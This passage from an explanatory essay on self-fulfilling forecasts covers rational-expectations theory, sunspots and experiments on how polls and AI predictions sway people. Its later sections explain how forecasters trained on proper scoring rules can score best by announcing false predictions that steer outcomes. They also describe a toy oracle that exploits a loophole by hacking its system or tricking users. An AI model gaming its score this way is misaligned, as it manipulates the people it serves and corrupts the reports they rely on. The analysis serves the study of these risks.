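That conclusion is reasonable for a market with one equilibrium that firms already expect. It fails in the city because residents who hear no forecast expect too much support, and nobody profits from correcting them. More importantly, even residents with rational expectations could respond to a forecast. They might correctly expect 0.2, then hear an announcement of 0.8, conclude that everyone else will believe it, and correctly expect 0.8 from then on. This cannot happen in Muth's model, which is linear and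 has a single solution.

### Why the reaction function may move

So far we have assumed that the reaction function stays fixed when the forecast changes. The Lucas critique is a general reason to doubt this. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the relationships economists estimate from past data depend on how people made decisions, and that people decide differently when policy changes. A model that fitted the past well may therefore be useless for predicting the effects of a new policy.

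One of his examples concerns inflation and output. Sellers see the price of their own goods but can't tell at once whether all prices are rising, so unexpected inflation leads them to produce more. Suppose each point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a per cent. While inflation averages two per cent and people expect that, a year of four per cent inflation raises output by one per cent, and a statistician will find what looks like a dependable trade-off. If the government then aims for four per cent every year, people come to expect four and the extra output disappears.

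The same could happen to an estimate of g. Suppose the AI learns how residents react while they take each forecast as news about their neighbours. If they later discover that the AI could have chosen among several correct forecasts, they may treat a forecast of 80 per cent as news about the AI and react less. The reaction function would then have changed, and that forecast might no longer be correct. An estimate of g is therefore valid only while people hold the same beliefs about how the AI chooses forecasts as they did when the data were collected.

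Lucas accepted that existing models forecast well over short periods, and he thought people's responses could become predictable if policy followed rules they understood. He wrote that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

### When an irrelevant signal decides

If several expectations would each come true if people held them, something has to determine which one they hold, and it can be unrelated to what they are predicting. Economists call an unrelated signal that plays this role a *sunspot*. Cass and Shell (1983) use the word in *Do Sunspots Matter?* for any random event that has no effect on people's tastes, their resources or what they can produce. Actual sunspots might not meet this definition, since they could affect harvests.

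Suppose the city's residents react to their own expectations just as they would to an announcement. They all believe that 80 per cent of them will come to want a car-free centre if New Year's Day is wet, and 20 per cent if it is dry. Whichever percentage the weather leads them to expect is the one that results. The belief about the weather is never wrong, so nobody has a reason to give it up.

Cass and Shell's simple examples are lotteries over outcomes that could each have occurred without the sunspot. They also constructed an economy where sunspots matter even though only one outcome could have occurred without them. Their model has two generations. The older generation can insure itself against the sunspot before it appears, but the younger one cannot because it is not yet born. If everyone could trade beforehand and agreed on the probabilities, sunspots would have no effect on who gets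 what.

When sunspots matter in Cass and Shell's model, some other allocation would make somebody better off and nobody worse off, at least by the usual standard, which counts someone as the same person whichever sunspot state they are born under. But this comparison assumes that tastes stay fixed, so it cannot be used to judge a signal that changes what residents want.

Costas Azariadis's 1981 paper *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* was among the first to show that sunspots can drive a rigorously specified economy. Many economists remained sceptical. They doubted that such beliefs could ever start, since responding to a sunspot makes sense only once many others already do. Woodford (1987) addressed this doubt in *Three Questions about Sunspot Equilibria as an Explanation of Economic Fluctuations*, describing a model in which people look at how much inflation followed each state of the sunspot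 signal in the past and expect the same again. In some cases the economy moves away from its steady state and settles into fluctuations that follow the signal.

But this requires a large enough share of the population to watch the same signal, so something has to make that signal stand out. Woodford thought the most likely signal was a small event with some real economic effect that people greatly overreact to. In laboratory markets, traders have coordinated on a signal with no real effect, but only when they shared an understanding of what it meant.

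Woodford also pointed out that institutions can remove the unwanted outcome. Deposit insurance does this for bank runs, as Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983. The depositors in Merton's parable would have had no reason to queue if the government had guaranteed their money. A city council might do something similar by promising a full bus service whatever residents turn out to want. If the promise made each resident's wishes depend less on everyone else's, the steep stretch of the reaction function would flatten, and only one forecast might then be correct.

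### What people would learn

Other economists have asked which expectations people would reach on their own. Evans and Honkapohja (2011), in *Learning as a Rational Foundation for Macroeconomics and Finance*, assume that people are about as clever as good economists, who do not know the true model of the economy but estimate one from data. People act on forecasts from their estimates, then update the estimates when they see what happened. In the simplest model, this process reaches rational expectations with probability one if the slope of the reaction is below one, and with probability zero if it is above one.

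Steep downward slopes don't prevent convergence here because estimating from all past data works like the averaging that stabilised the wheat market. For forecasts of several numbers, the slides *Adaptive Learning* require the eigenvalues of the reaction's matrix of slopes to have real parts below one. In the earlier forecast of support for a car-free centre and for trams, the eigenvalues are i and −i. Their real parts are zero, so averaging all the results so far gradually leads to the correct forecast, whereas publishing each new result as the next forecast never reached it.

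In the city, learning rules out 0.5 and leaves both 0.2 and 0.8. Residents reach one or the other depending on where their expectations begin, and from the baseline they would reach 0.2. The theory also assumes that conditions stay the same long enough for people to learn from them, but a city with one result every five years has only twenty in a century. If people suspect that the world is changing and give more weight to recent data, their expectations keep moving around the equilibrium and can stray far from it for long periods.

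None of this makes 0.2 the better outcome. Evans and Honkapohja note that learning can lead people into inefficient self-fulfilling fluctuations. *Learning, convergence, and stability* (Evans and Honkapohja, 1994) lists other criteria economists have used to choose among equilibria, such as the smallest variance or the fewest variables. These criteria don't measure welfare either.

### What people could work out

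People might also reach an equilibrium by reasoning, before they have any experience of it. Guesnerie (1992), in *An Exploration of the Eductive Justifications of the Rational-Expectations Hypothesis*, asks when this would work. He imagines farmers who decide how much to plant without consulting one another. They are all rational and know how the market works, they all know this about one another, and so on without limit.

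In the first wheat market, the price cannot exceed 12, its level if nobody plants anything. No farmer will plant for a price above 12, so the price cannot fall below 12 − 6 = 6. Every farmer can work this out, so none will plant for a price below 6, and the price cannot exceed 9. Repeating the argument raises the minimum to 7.5 and lowers the maximum to 8.25, and the range eventually shrinks to 8. Guesnerie calls this *eductive* reasoning.

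It fails in the second market, where the price is 20 − 1.5E. The price cannot exceed 20, but planting for a price of 20 would drive it to zero, so the farmers cannot rule out any price in between. Guesnerie's condition is that demand must respond to price more strongly than supply does. Farmers in this market would find the correct price of 8 by averaging past prices, but not by reasoning alone.

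Residents of the city can start from the fact that support must lie between 0 and 1. Applying the reaction function repeatedly narrows this range to 0.1–0.9, then 0.15–0.85, and finally 0.2–0.8. The reasoning cannot narrow it further because everyone could consistently expect any of the three fixed points. If residents were already certain that support would be between 0.7 and 0.9, the same steps would lead them to 0.8, and certainty about a range around 0.2 would likewise lead them to 0.2.

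Guesnerie has described eductive stability as very demanding when nothing limits people's initial expectations. Evans, Guesnerie and McGough (2014), in *Eductive Stability in Real Business Cycle Models*, found that even the only rational-expectations equilibrium of a standard business cycle model never passes the test, because people's plans are too sensitive to what they expect. If an equilibrium does pass, clever people could predict it, but that is not a reason to prefer it.

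### What everyone hears

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin studied what happens when people also hear something in public. Their best-known model, from 2002, has people who want to act in line with the facts but also in line with one another. Each person has a private estimate of the facts, and everyone hears the same public one. Let a be the precision of the public estimate (one divided by its variance), b the precision of the private estimate, and r the weight people put on matching others. The share of attention that goes to the public estimate is then

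a / (a + (1 − r)b)

If the two estimates are equally precise, a person who cared only about the facts would weight them equally. If matching others matters as much as the facts, so that r is one half, the public estimate gets two thirds of the weight. It gets more weight because everyone else has heard it too, not because it is more accurate.

Mistakes in a public estimate therefore do more damage than the same mistakes in private ones, and Morris and Shin showed that making the public estimate more precise can leave people worse off. Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that in their model this happens only if the public estimate is less than an eighth as precise as the private ones, so it is unlikely with a very good forecaster. The model also measures welfare by how close people's actions come to a fact that does not depend on them. The city has no such fact, because its residents' future preferences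 depend on what they hear.

Morris and Shin's earlier work, on currency crises, is more directly relevant to choosing among equilibria. A speculative attack succeeds if enough speculators join it. If they all know exactly how strong the economy is, both an attack and no attack can be self-fulfilling. If each has a slightly different private estimate, only one outcome remains possible for each state of the economy. This outcome is the one that looks safer to a person unsure what others will do, even if everyone would prefer the other. A sufficiently precise public estimate makes both outcomes possible again.

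A trusted forecast is a better coordinating signal than any sunspot. Residents know that their neighbours have read it, and it states the outcome to expect, so nobody has to interpret it as they would a wet New Year's Day. It also supplies the starting beliefs that the theories of learning and reasoning take as given. Learning leads to 0.2 if expectations begin at the baseline, but an announcement of 0.8 moves them into the range from which learning leads to 0.8. Reasoning leads to 0.8 if everyone is already certain that support will be near 0.8, and the announcement can create that certainty. Under either theory, 0.8 would then count as the stable outcome, even though the city would have drifted towards 0.2 without the AI.

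The number of correct forecasts depends on how far residents trust the AI. Suppose an announcement moves their expectation only halfway from 0.4, the share they would otherwise expect, to the announced figure. Announcing 0.8 then leads them to expect 0.6 and produces a share of 0.7, so the forecast is wrong. The only correct announcement is about 0.27, which leads residents to expect about 0.33 and produces a share of about 0.27. A second correct forecast, 0.7, appears only when residents move two thirds of the way. If they move further than that, there are three correct forecasts, which approach 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as trust becomes complete. If the AI's accuracy persuades residents to trust it fully, it will therefore have three correct forecasts to choose from, even if it began with only one.

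## Measuring how people react to a forecast

The AI in the example knows the city's reaction function. A real forecaster would have to estimate it, and past forecasts are a poor guide. Suppose an AI announces 0.8, and five years later 80 per cent of residents want a car-free centre. The forecast may have persuaded half the city, but the result would be the same if nobody had read it and 80 per cent were going to want a car-free centre anyway. Each forecast gives only one point on the reaction function, and many different functions pass through that point.

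More forecasts do not help measure how people react if they are all accurate. If an AI perfectly forecasts the outcomes in twenty cities whose residents ignore forecasts, plotting the outcomes against the forecasts gives a line with a slope of one. This makes it look as if people did exactly what the AI announced, although the true reaction function in every city is flat.

Asking people what they think others want has a similar flaw. Rothschild and Malhotra note in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?* (2014) that people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, sometimes out of wishful thinking. Their opinions will then match what they think is the majority view even if the majority has never influenced them.

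### Randomising the number

An experiment avoids these problems by randomly assigning the figure each person reads. If people who read a high figure then want the thing predicted more than people who read a low one, and the difference is too large to be chance, the figure caused it. Each figure tested gives one point on the curve, and a group that reads no figure gives the baseline.

Rothschild and Malhotra came closest to tracing a whole curve this way. They asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a referendum: reducing troop levels in Afghanistan, more free trade agreements, and public financing of elections. After some unrelated questions, each person read what percentage of Americans supported the policy, supposedly according to the best available polls, and then answered again. The researchers had actually picked the percentage at random from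 13 values between 20 and 80.

Raising the figure from 20 to 80 per cent increased support by about 8 points. That is a slope of 0.14, compared with slopes of 0.5 and 2 in the city's reaction function. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade, but for Afghanistan (6.3) and public financing (3.5) it was too small to distinguish from chance. Free trade divided Americans less neatly by party, and more people had no firm view of it. Across all three issues, people who began exactly undecided moved by almost 19 points, a slope of 0.31, and people who began certain hardly moved.

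If the slope were 0.14, the bandwagon effect among Simon's voters would matter little to a polling company. The correct forecast for candidate A would be about 57 per cent instead of 62, and an uncorrected published forecast of 56 per cent would be wrong by less than one percentage point.

The result also limits how far apart correct forecasts could be. A correct forecast matches the support that follows its announcement, so if support never falls when the announced figure rises, two correct forecasts cannot differ by more than the total rise in support. Between announced figures of 20 and 80 per cent, support rose by about 8 points in the experiment, whereas it rises by 60 in the city. An AI forecasting support on the experiment's three issues would therefore have had only similar correct forecasts to choose from.

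The experiment may understate the effect of a public forecast. People answered minutes after reading the figure, and Rothschild and Malhotra did not question them again later. Participants also had no reason to think that their neighbours had read the same figure, and that belief is much of what makes a public announcement powerful. Some may have only partly believed the figure. If it moved their expectations only halfway, the slope for a fully believed figure would be about 0.27, still well below one.

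### Followers and resisters

A small average effect can hide many switched votes, because people who follow the majority and people who resist it cancel out. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, asked 1,007 Polish voters about their plans a month before the 2019 parliamentary election and about their actual votes just after it. Of those who had planned to vote for a trailing party, 22.1 per cent switched to one of the two leading parties, and 14.4 per cent of the leading parties' supporters switched the other way. About one voter in six switched, but the leading parties' combined share only fell from 64.1 to 62.8 per cent. The study was not randomised, and many of these voters may have switched for reasons unrelated to the polls.

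Lammers and colleagues then ran two randomised experiments with about 200 people each. Participants chose a candidate in an imaginary election and read that either 90 or 10 per cent of the other voters agreed with them. Some had to imagine that they had forgotten a little about the election, and others had to imagine that they thought it fair for both candidates to have a say. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to switch.

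| Americans' own candidate | Had forgotten a little | Thinking about fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Leading | 2.4 | 3.6 |

These differences are about three quarters of a standard deviation, large for this kind of study. The European results showed the same pattern more weakly, and among supporters of the leading candidate the difference could have been due to chance. All of this was hypothetical, but the results suggest that the same people might follow a forecast on one question and resist it on another, depending on what they have in mind when they read it.

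Evidence from real elections is also mixed. Lammers and colleagues describe research on Brazil's 2018 presidential election, in which people who voted after the first results were out, because of technical faults, tended to favour the leading candidates. In India, where a ban on publishing polls took effect at different times in different states, support for trailing parties was higher where voters could see the polls.

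Smaller experiments do not settle how people react to forecasts. Fleitas (1971), in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects in Minimal-Information Elections*, found that people switched only after receiving emotional messages as well as poll results. The survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found that voters moved towards a party that was gaining in the polls, and found no underdog effect. A forecaster therefore cannot assume even the sign of the slope, which helps determine whether several forecasts can be correct.

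### Why people follow a majority

People may follow a majority because they think it knows something, because they want to fit in, or because expecting to lose is uncomfortable. Their reason affects how long an estimated curve stays valid. The Lucas critique applies mainly to residents who learn from the forecast, because those who want to fit in will keep following the majority as long as they expect their neighbours to.

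An experimenter can separate these motives by removing one at a time. Making answers anonymous removes most of the pressure to fit in. If the majority clearly knows no more than the reader, the reader has no reason to learn from it. Asking the same people before and after announcing the figure identifies those who resist it, because their answers move away from it.

The limited evidence favours learning, or at least a mental shortcut that resembles it. In the Polish study, voters who did badly on a quiz about politics were more likely to switch to a leading party, but voters with a strong need to belong were not. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed an experiment in which 14,000 people could listen to unknown songs and download them. A song's popularity influenced whether people listened to it, but not whether they downloaded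 it after listening.

Following a poll can even be rational. *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls* (Cukierman, 1986) models an election in which some voters know how able the candidates are and others infer it from the polls. If the public moves to the right, the right-wing candidate's poll numbers rise, and the uninformed voters partly mistake this for a sign of ability. More of them then vote for that candidate, so the poll amplifies the original shift. But it is still unsettled which motive for following polls dominates. Malhotra and Rothschild, writing about their own experiment, leave open whether people were joining the winning side or learning about the policies.

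### Whether a false figure sustains itself

In *Do Polls Influence Opinions?*, Arnesen, Johannesson and colleagues (2017) tested repeated announcements on 4,582 Norwegians. They asked whether Norway should accept more Syrian refugees than planned and whether measles vaccination should be compulsory. In each round of about 425 participants, some saw a pie chart of the answers from the previous group that had been shown a chart, and the rest saw no chart. The first chart used only the first 10 to 15 answers, to make a misleading start more likely.

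On refugees, the opening chart showed 40 per cent in favour, and the next two groups to see a chart were 52 and 61 per cent in favour. People who saw no chart gave similar answers, with no significant difference in any round, so the rise does not show a reaction to the polls. The vaccination chart, which started at 93 per cent, clearly changed what people thought others wanted. It had no significant effect on the average answer, but support was already so high that it had little room to rise.

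These results are compatible with the shallow slope in the American experiment. At a slope of 0.14, a poll that is 15 points off shifts answers by about two points, which is too small a change to detect with groups of a few hundred people.

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tried a more drastic manipulation in 2008, in another round of the song experiment. Visitors to a website saw 48 unknown songs and how often earlier visitors had downloaded each one. The researchers later inverted the ranking, giving the most popular song the lowest count and the least popular the highest. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the data, counting a song as better if more people downloaded it without seeing any counts.

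The weaker songs got extra downloads because of the false counts, but the better songs began to recover. In all 20 pairs where the reversal had favoured the weaker song, the better song's share of new downloads was higher than its displayed share. Among the second half of visitors, the best song got more downloads than the worst, even though it had been moved to the bottom of the list. The totals were 75 to 74 in one run and 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended before the recovery was complete.

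Van de Rijt argues that, in general, a false lead can last only if people choose the option at least as often as others are shown to have chosen it. In the city's notation, g(p) must be at least p. He checked this in several earlier experiments, where the false figures favoured an option no better than its rival.

| Task | Displayed share | Share who then chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the length of a line, everyone else wrong | 100% | 37% |
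| The same, with one correct answer among the others | 87.5% | 9% |
| Guessing which urn a ball came from | 90% | 77% |
| The same, with a smaller majority | 64% | 57% |
| Signing a petition | 99% | 52% |
| Rating identical wines | 100% | 66% |

Solomon Asch's experiments with lines in the 1950s show that a steep slope is not enough for a false figure to last. As the displayed share giving the wrong answer rose from 87.5 to 100 per cent, the share of subjects who gave it rose by 28 points, a slope of more than two. But the outcome never came close to matching the displayed figure. Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment with seven choices, on topics from wallpaper to election candidates. He continued it until the shares settled, and the better option won every time.

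However, crowds do not correct every error. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave over 100,000 new comments on a website a false upvote, a false downvote or neither. Users made up for the downvotes, but a single false upvote raised final ratings by 25 per cent on average, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*. An experimenter who tested only forecasts that were too low would have missed this upward effect.

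A more serious obstacle to applying these results to the city is that Van de Rijt deliberately chose situations in which popularity did not change an option's worth. A song, for example, sounds the same however many people have downloaded it. Popularity does affect the worth of the car-free centre, and none of these experiments measures how strongly people react when popularity makes an option better.

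### When people think an AI has predicted them

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports how participants reacted to a prediction about themselves that they thought an AI had made. The task was a version of Newcomb's paradox. Box A contained one dollar, and Box B contained either three dollars or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B.

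Participants learn that an AI has already predicted whether they will take only Box B or both Box A and Box B. Box B contains three dollars if the AI predicted they would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted they would take both. Participants do not know the prediction and cannot change what is in the boxes, so taking both always pays one dollar more, the amount in Box A. But people who believe the AI can foresee their choice may take only Box B, hoping it contains the three dollars.

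No AI actually predicted anything. In a study of 200 people, 41 per cent took only Box B when they thought an AI had filled it, and 26 per cent when they thought a random wheel had. In a larger study of 601 people, the figures were 42 to 45 per cent and 15 per cent. Predictions attributed to human experts also had this effect. When 303 people read stories with the same structure, such as one about a job interview, 27 per cent made the equivalent choice after an AI's prediction, 37 per cent after a human expert's and 11 per cent after none.

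The effect is well established, but its cause is less clear. Naito and Shirado think many participants treated their own choice as a clue to what the AI had predicted. But participants in the larger study put the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average, which is too low to justify giving up the guaranteed dollar. At that accuracy, someone who reasons this way should expect 0.62 × 3 = 1.86 dollars from Box B alone and 1 + 0.38 × 3 = 2.14 dollars from both boxes. Taking Box B alone pays more only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. Participants who took one box also rated the AI about as accurate as those who took both did.

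Another 201 people played five rounds and learned the prediction and their winnings after each. The AI always predicted "both boxes" for half of them and "only Box B" for the other half. In the first group, the share taking only Box B fell to 30.6 per cent by the last round, so the prediction was right 69 per cent of the time in that round. Choices in the second group hardly changed. Overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although the predictions never changed.

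The prediction also decided what was in Box B, which explains this more simply than Naito and Shirado's comparison to a self-fulfilling prophecy. When the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes, those who took only Box B found it empty every time, so they didn't need any faith in AI to start taking both. In the other group, Box B always held three dollars, so there was less reason to change. The more striking result is that 30.6 per cent were still leaving a dollar behind after four rounds of feedback. This is twice the share in the earlier study's random condition, though the studies were separate and one had only a single round.

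The experiment measured choices, and participants rarely said they chose an option because they liked it better. Their choices may have changed without any change in what they wanted, as with the resident who signs a petition only after learning that others support her cause.

### Forecasting how preferences change

A forecaster also has to know where preferences would go if nobody reacted to a forecast. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) tested a language model's ability to predict changes in attitudes using the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972. He gave the model results up to 2010 and asked it to predict the 2024 answers to 16 questions, on subjects from gun permits to premarital sex. Its mean error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change. The model tended to underestimate change. For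 example, support for allowing abortion for any reason rose from 44 to 60 per cent, but the model predicted 46.

The model's training data ran to September 2021 and may have covered much of the change it was predicting, so this was not really a 14-year forecast. A stricter test used GPT-4o, whose data ended in October 2023. The share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations had risen for decades, reaching 62 per cent in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69 per cent for 2024, with a 90 per cent interval of 66 to 72. The actual figure was 55 per cent, though some of the fall may reflect the survey's move from face-to-face interviews to the web. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

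Individual preferences are also hard to measure. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the questions over up to two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same question 6 to 20 per cent of the time, more often when the choice was hard. Models trained on people's answers had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for participants with the least stable answers than for those with the most stable.

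An experimenter who counts everyone whose answer changes after a forecast will find changes even if the forecast had no effect. Suppose each person misreports their own preference one time in ten, at random. Then 18 per cent will answer differently when asked twice, although nobody's preference has changed. The experimenter therefore needs a comparison group that answers the same questions twice without reading a forecast.

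Language models might offer a shortcut, since they can predict reactions to announcements nobody has made. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate participants in 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, relays a warning that simulated respondents can't directly replace real people.

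The city also needs predictions of the right size, which a high correlation does not guarantee. Predictions that were all twice the true size would still correlate perfectly with the truth, but they would turn a slope of 0.6, which allows only one correct forecast, into a slope of 1.2, which may allow several. The more recent *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-5.4's choice between two life stories predicts a person's choice better than another person's choice does. This result concerns what people want now, not how a forecast would change it.

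### From the experiments to the city's curve

None of these experiments measured a lasting change in what people want. The poll experiments recorded opinions within a single survey, and the song and box experiments recorded choices. The General Social Survey follows attitudes over decades, but its respondents never read Ghenis's forecasts, so his results can't be used to estimate the slope of a reaction function.

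The reaction to a forecast could be weaker or stronger after five years than after five minutes. At a slope of 0.14, an announcement that is 30 points too high raises support by about four points. Once residents can see how many of their neighbours want a car-free centre, they react to that figure instead, and the effect shrinks to about half a point. But if the owners of shops and bus routes believe the forecast and change them in the meantime, the effect could grow.

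To find out, researchers would have to randomise whole cities instead of individuals, so that neighbours read the same forecast and local businesses could respond to it. They would have to ask residents about complete situations, such as a busy car-free centre and a deserted one, to tell a changed preference from a changed expectation. At the end, they would have to tell residents that the forecast had been chosen at random, then ask again a year later to see which preferences had lasted. The study would take many cities and most of a decade, and most of the cities would receive a forecast that the researchers expected to be wrong.

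The estimate would also have to be precise. Suppose the city's true curve is six points lower than the AI thinks, about the mean error in Ghenis's test. The three correct forecasts are then 0.08, 0.56 and 0.68 instead of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the curve is more than ten points lower, the upper two no longer exist. GPT-4o's estimate for same-sex relations was 14 points too high. With an error that large, the AI would announce 0.8 when the only correct forecast is zero, and support would reach only 0.66.

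## What a forecaster scored on accuracy will announce

An AI that knew the city's reaction function exactly might still not announce 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Developers often train a forecaster by scoring its forecasts against what happens, and if the forecasts influence what happens, a false one can earn the best score.

### Why honesty normally pays

A *scoring rule* assigns a score to a forecast based on what happens. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster who believes an event has probability q can get the best expected score by announcing q. It is *strictly proper* if every other announcement has a worse expected score.

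The most familiar strictly proper rule, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, penalises the squared error. A forecaster who announces a probability p of rain loses (1 − p)² if it rains and p² if it stays dry. If she believes the chance of rain is 70 per cent, her expected loss is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

She can reduce the first term to zero by announcing 0.7. The 0.21 measures how unpredictable the weather is, and no announcement can change it. The logarithmic rule, which is also strictly proper, scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers train large language models with this rule.

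The guarantee of honesty depends on the forecaster being unable to influence the event, a condition John McCarthy spelled out in 1956. Most later work takes this condition for granted, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025). Without it, the 0.21 is no longer fixed, and a forecaster can reduce her loss by making the event easier to predict as well as by being right.

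Choosing another strictly proper rule does not remove this second incentive. Under every such rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of the probability, so it is highest at a probability of 0 or 1. A flat curve would leave the forecaster nothing to gain from a more predictable world, but no strictly proper rule has one.

### The best score in the city

Suppose the developers draw one resident at random after five years, record 1 if that resident wants a car-free centre and 0 if not, and penalise the AI's squared error. Its expected loss after announcing p is

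g(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − g(p))p² = p² − 2p·g(p) + g(p)

This equals (p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p)), the squared error of the announcement plus the unpredictability of a single resident.

| Announcement | Share that follows | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.1875 | 0.19 |
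| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The announcements "nobody" and "everybody" score best, although both are false because one resident in ten will disagree either way. They are *performatively optimal*, meaning that no other announcement has a lower loss when each is scored against the outcome it would cause.

The AI can reduce its loss by announcing 0.18 instead of the correct forecast, 0.20. Support then falls to 0.19, so the AI is wrong by one percentage point, which adds 0.0001 to its loss. But residents' preferences also become slightly more alike, which subtracts 0.0061. For any announcement p up to 0.4, the loss is 0.1 + 0.3p, so within this range the AI does best by announcing zero.

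The correct announcements 0.2 and 0.8 tie because they are equally far from one half, and a trivial change in the rule breaks the tie. Suppose the developers add a bonus of one point whenever the resident they draw wants the cars gone. A forecaster without influence would announce the same number as before, so the rule is still strictly proper. But the AI now expects a net score of 0.64 if it announces 0.8 and only 0.04 if it announces 0.2. It does best by announcing 1, for an expected net score of 0.80.

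A forecaster scored by the logarithmic rule will avoid announcing zero, because the penalty is infinite if the resident turns out to want a car-free centre. Its best announcements are about 0.054 and 0.946. The lower one leads to support of 12.7 per cent, so it is still wrong by more than seven percentage points.

Drawing more residents helps only if the developers average the answers first and compare the announcement with that average. If they score each answer separately and average the losses, the expected loss stays the same. Averaging the answers first raises the best low announcement from 0 to 0.13 with ten residents and to 0.194 with a hundred. If the developers count the whole city, the unpredictability disappears and all three correct announcements have a loss of zero. A forecaster of population shares is therefore better placed than a forecaster of single events, such as whether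 a particular bank will fail. But chatbot developers generally train reward models on individual judgements, scored one at a time.

### How large the errors can be

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond the city's straight-line reactions. For any strictly proper rule and any announcement short of complete certainty, they can construct a reaction function under which that announcement is the only correct one but another scores better. This can happen even when the reaction is damped, with a slope below one everywhere. They also show that, under fairly mild conditions, if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, the probability that a correct announcement short of certainty also scores best is zero.

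Oesterheld and colleagues also bound how far off the announcement can be. With squared error and two possible answers, the error is at most the steepest slope of the reaction multiplied by the announcement's distance from one half. At a slope of 0.2, the error can reach ten percentage points.

Suppose residents reacted with the slope of 0.14 that Rothschild and Malhotra measured in their poll experiment, and 0.20 was the only correct announcement. The best-scoring announcement would be about 0.14, and support would then be 0.19. The forecast would be off by about five points, even though the slope is too shallow to allow several correct forecasts. The forecaster would gain little from this error, because its expected loss would fall only from 0.160 to about 0.158.

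For questions with two answers, some strictly proper rules make the error as small as one likes by using penalties that grow exponentially as the announced probability rises. Under one such rule, the AI would announce 0.82 in the city, and 81 per cent of residents would then want the cars gone. Under its mirror image, the AI would announce 0.18, and 19 per cent would want them gone. Both announcements are nearly correct, but by choosing the rule the developers have in effect chosen the city's future. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a strictly proper rule gives the best score to either the highest or the lowest correct announcement, so the middle one, 0.5, never scores best.

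These rules are also hard to use. Oesterheld and colleagues compare them to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy on forecasts near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy on forecasts near one half. They prove that every rule with such tight error limits rewards accuracy this unevenly. An AI trained on one might forecast badly where accuracy earned little reward.

With three or more answers, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all reactions of a given strength. This would affect the city's forecast if it covered residents who want no cars, fewer cars or no change. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated questions with five answers, using squared error and 948 random linear reaction functions. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast's probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.100, which is about the error from overstating one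 answer by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The distance was above 0.138 in a quarter of cases. Because the reaction functions were random, these figures are weak evidence of how wrong a forecast about real people would be.

### A toy oracle with a loophole

Hudson traces this worry about oracles to a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke. Armstrong later built a toy model in which an oracle predicts a number between −5 and 5 and is penalized by the squared error. The prediction affects both the average outcome and how much outcomes vary.

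Two predictions, −2 and 4, are correct on average. At −2 the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, so the expected loss is 1. At 4 the standard deviation is 4, so the expected loss is 16. But if the oracle predicts −2.5, the outcome is always −3. That prediction is half a unit too high, yet its loss is only 0.25. Armstrong also put a loophole at 2.5, where the oracle gets a perfect score by hacking the system or tricking the people who use it.

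An oracle that could choose only whole numbers tried each in turn and settled on −2 or −3, both with a loss of 1. When Armstrong let it choose in steps of 0.1, it found the loophole and used it from then on. A third oracle ignored its own influence and predicted the average of past outcomes. In 69.3 per cent of runs it ended at 4, the correct prediction with the loss of 16, and in the rest it got stuck at −5 with a loss of 9. The third oracle did not deliberately steer the outcome, but it ended with much worse predictions than the oracles that searched.

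Armstrong argued separately that even a correct forecast can be arbitrarily bad. In his example, a donor has written a £1 million cheque to a charity but first asks the charity to predict the amount. Whatever it predicts, he gives one pound less, though never less than nothing. The only correct prediction is zero. If he instead gave one pound more, up to £2 million, the only correct prediction would be £2 million. Both results would be the same if the difference were a penny instead of a pound.

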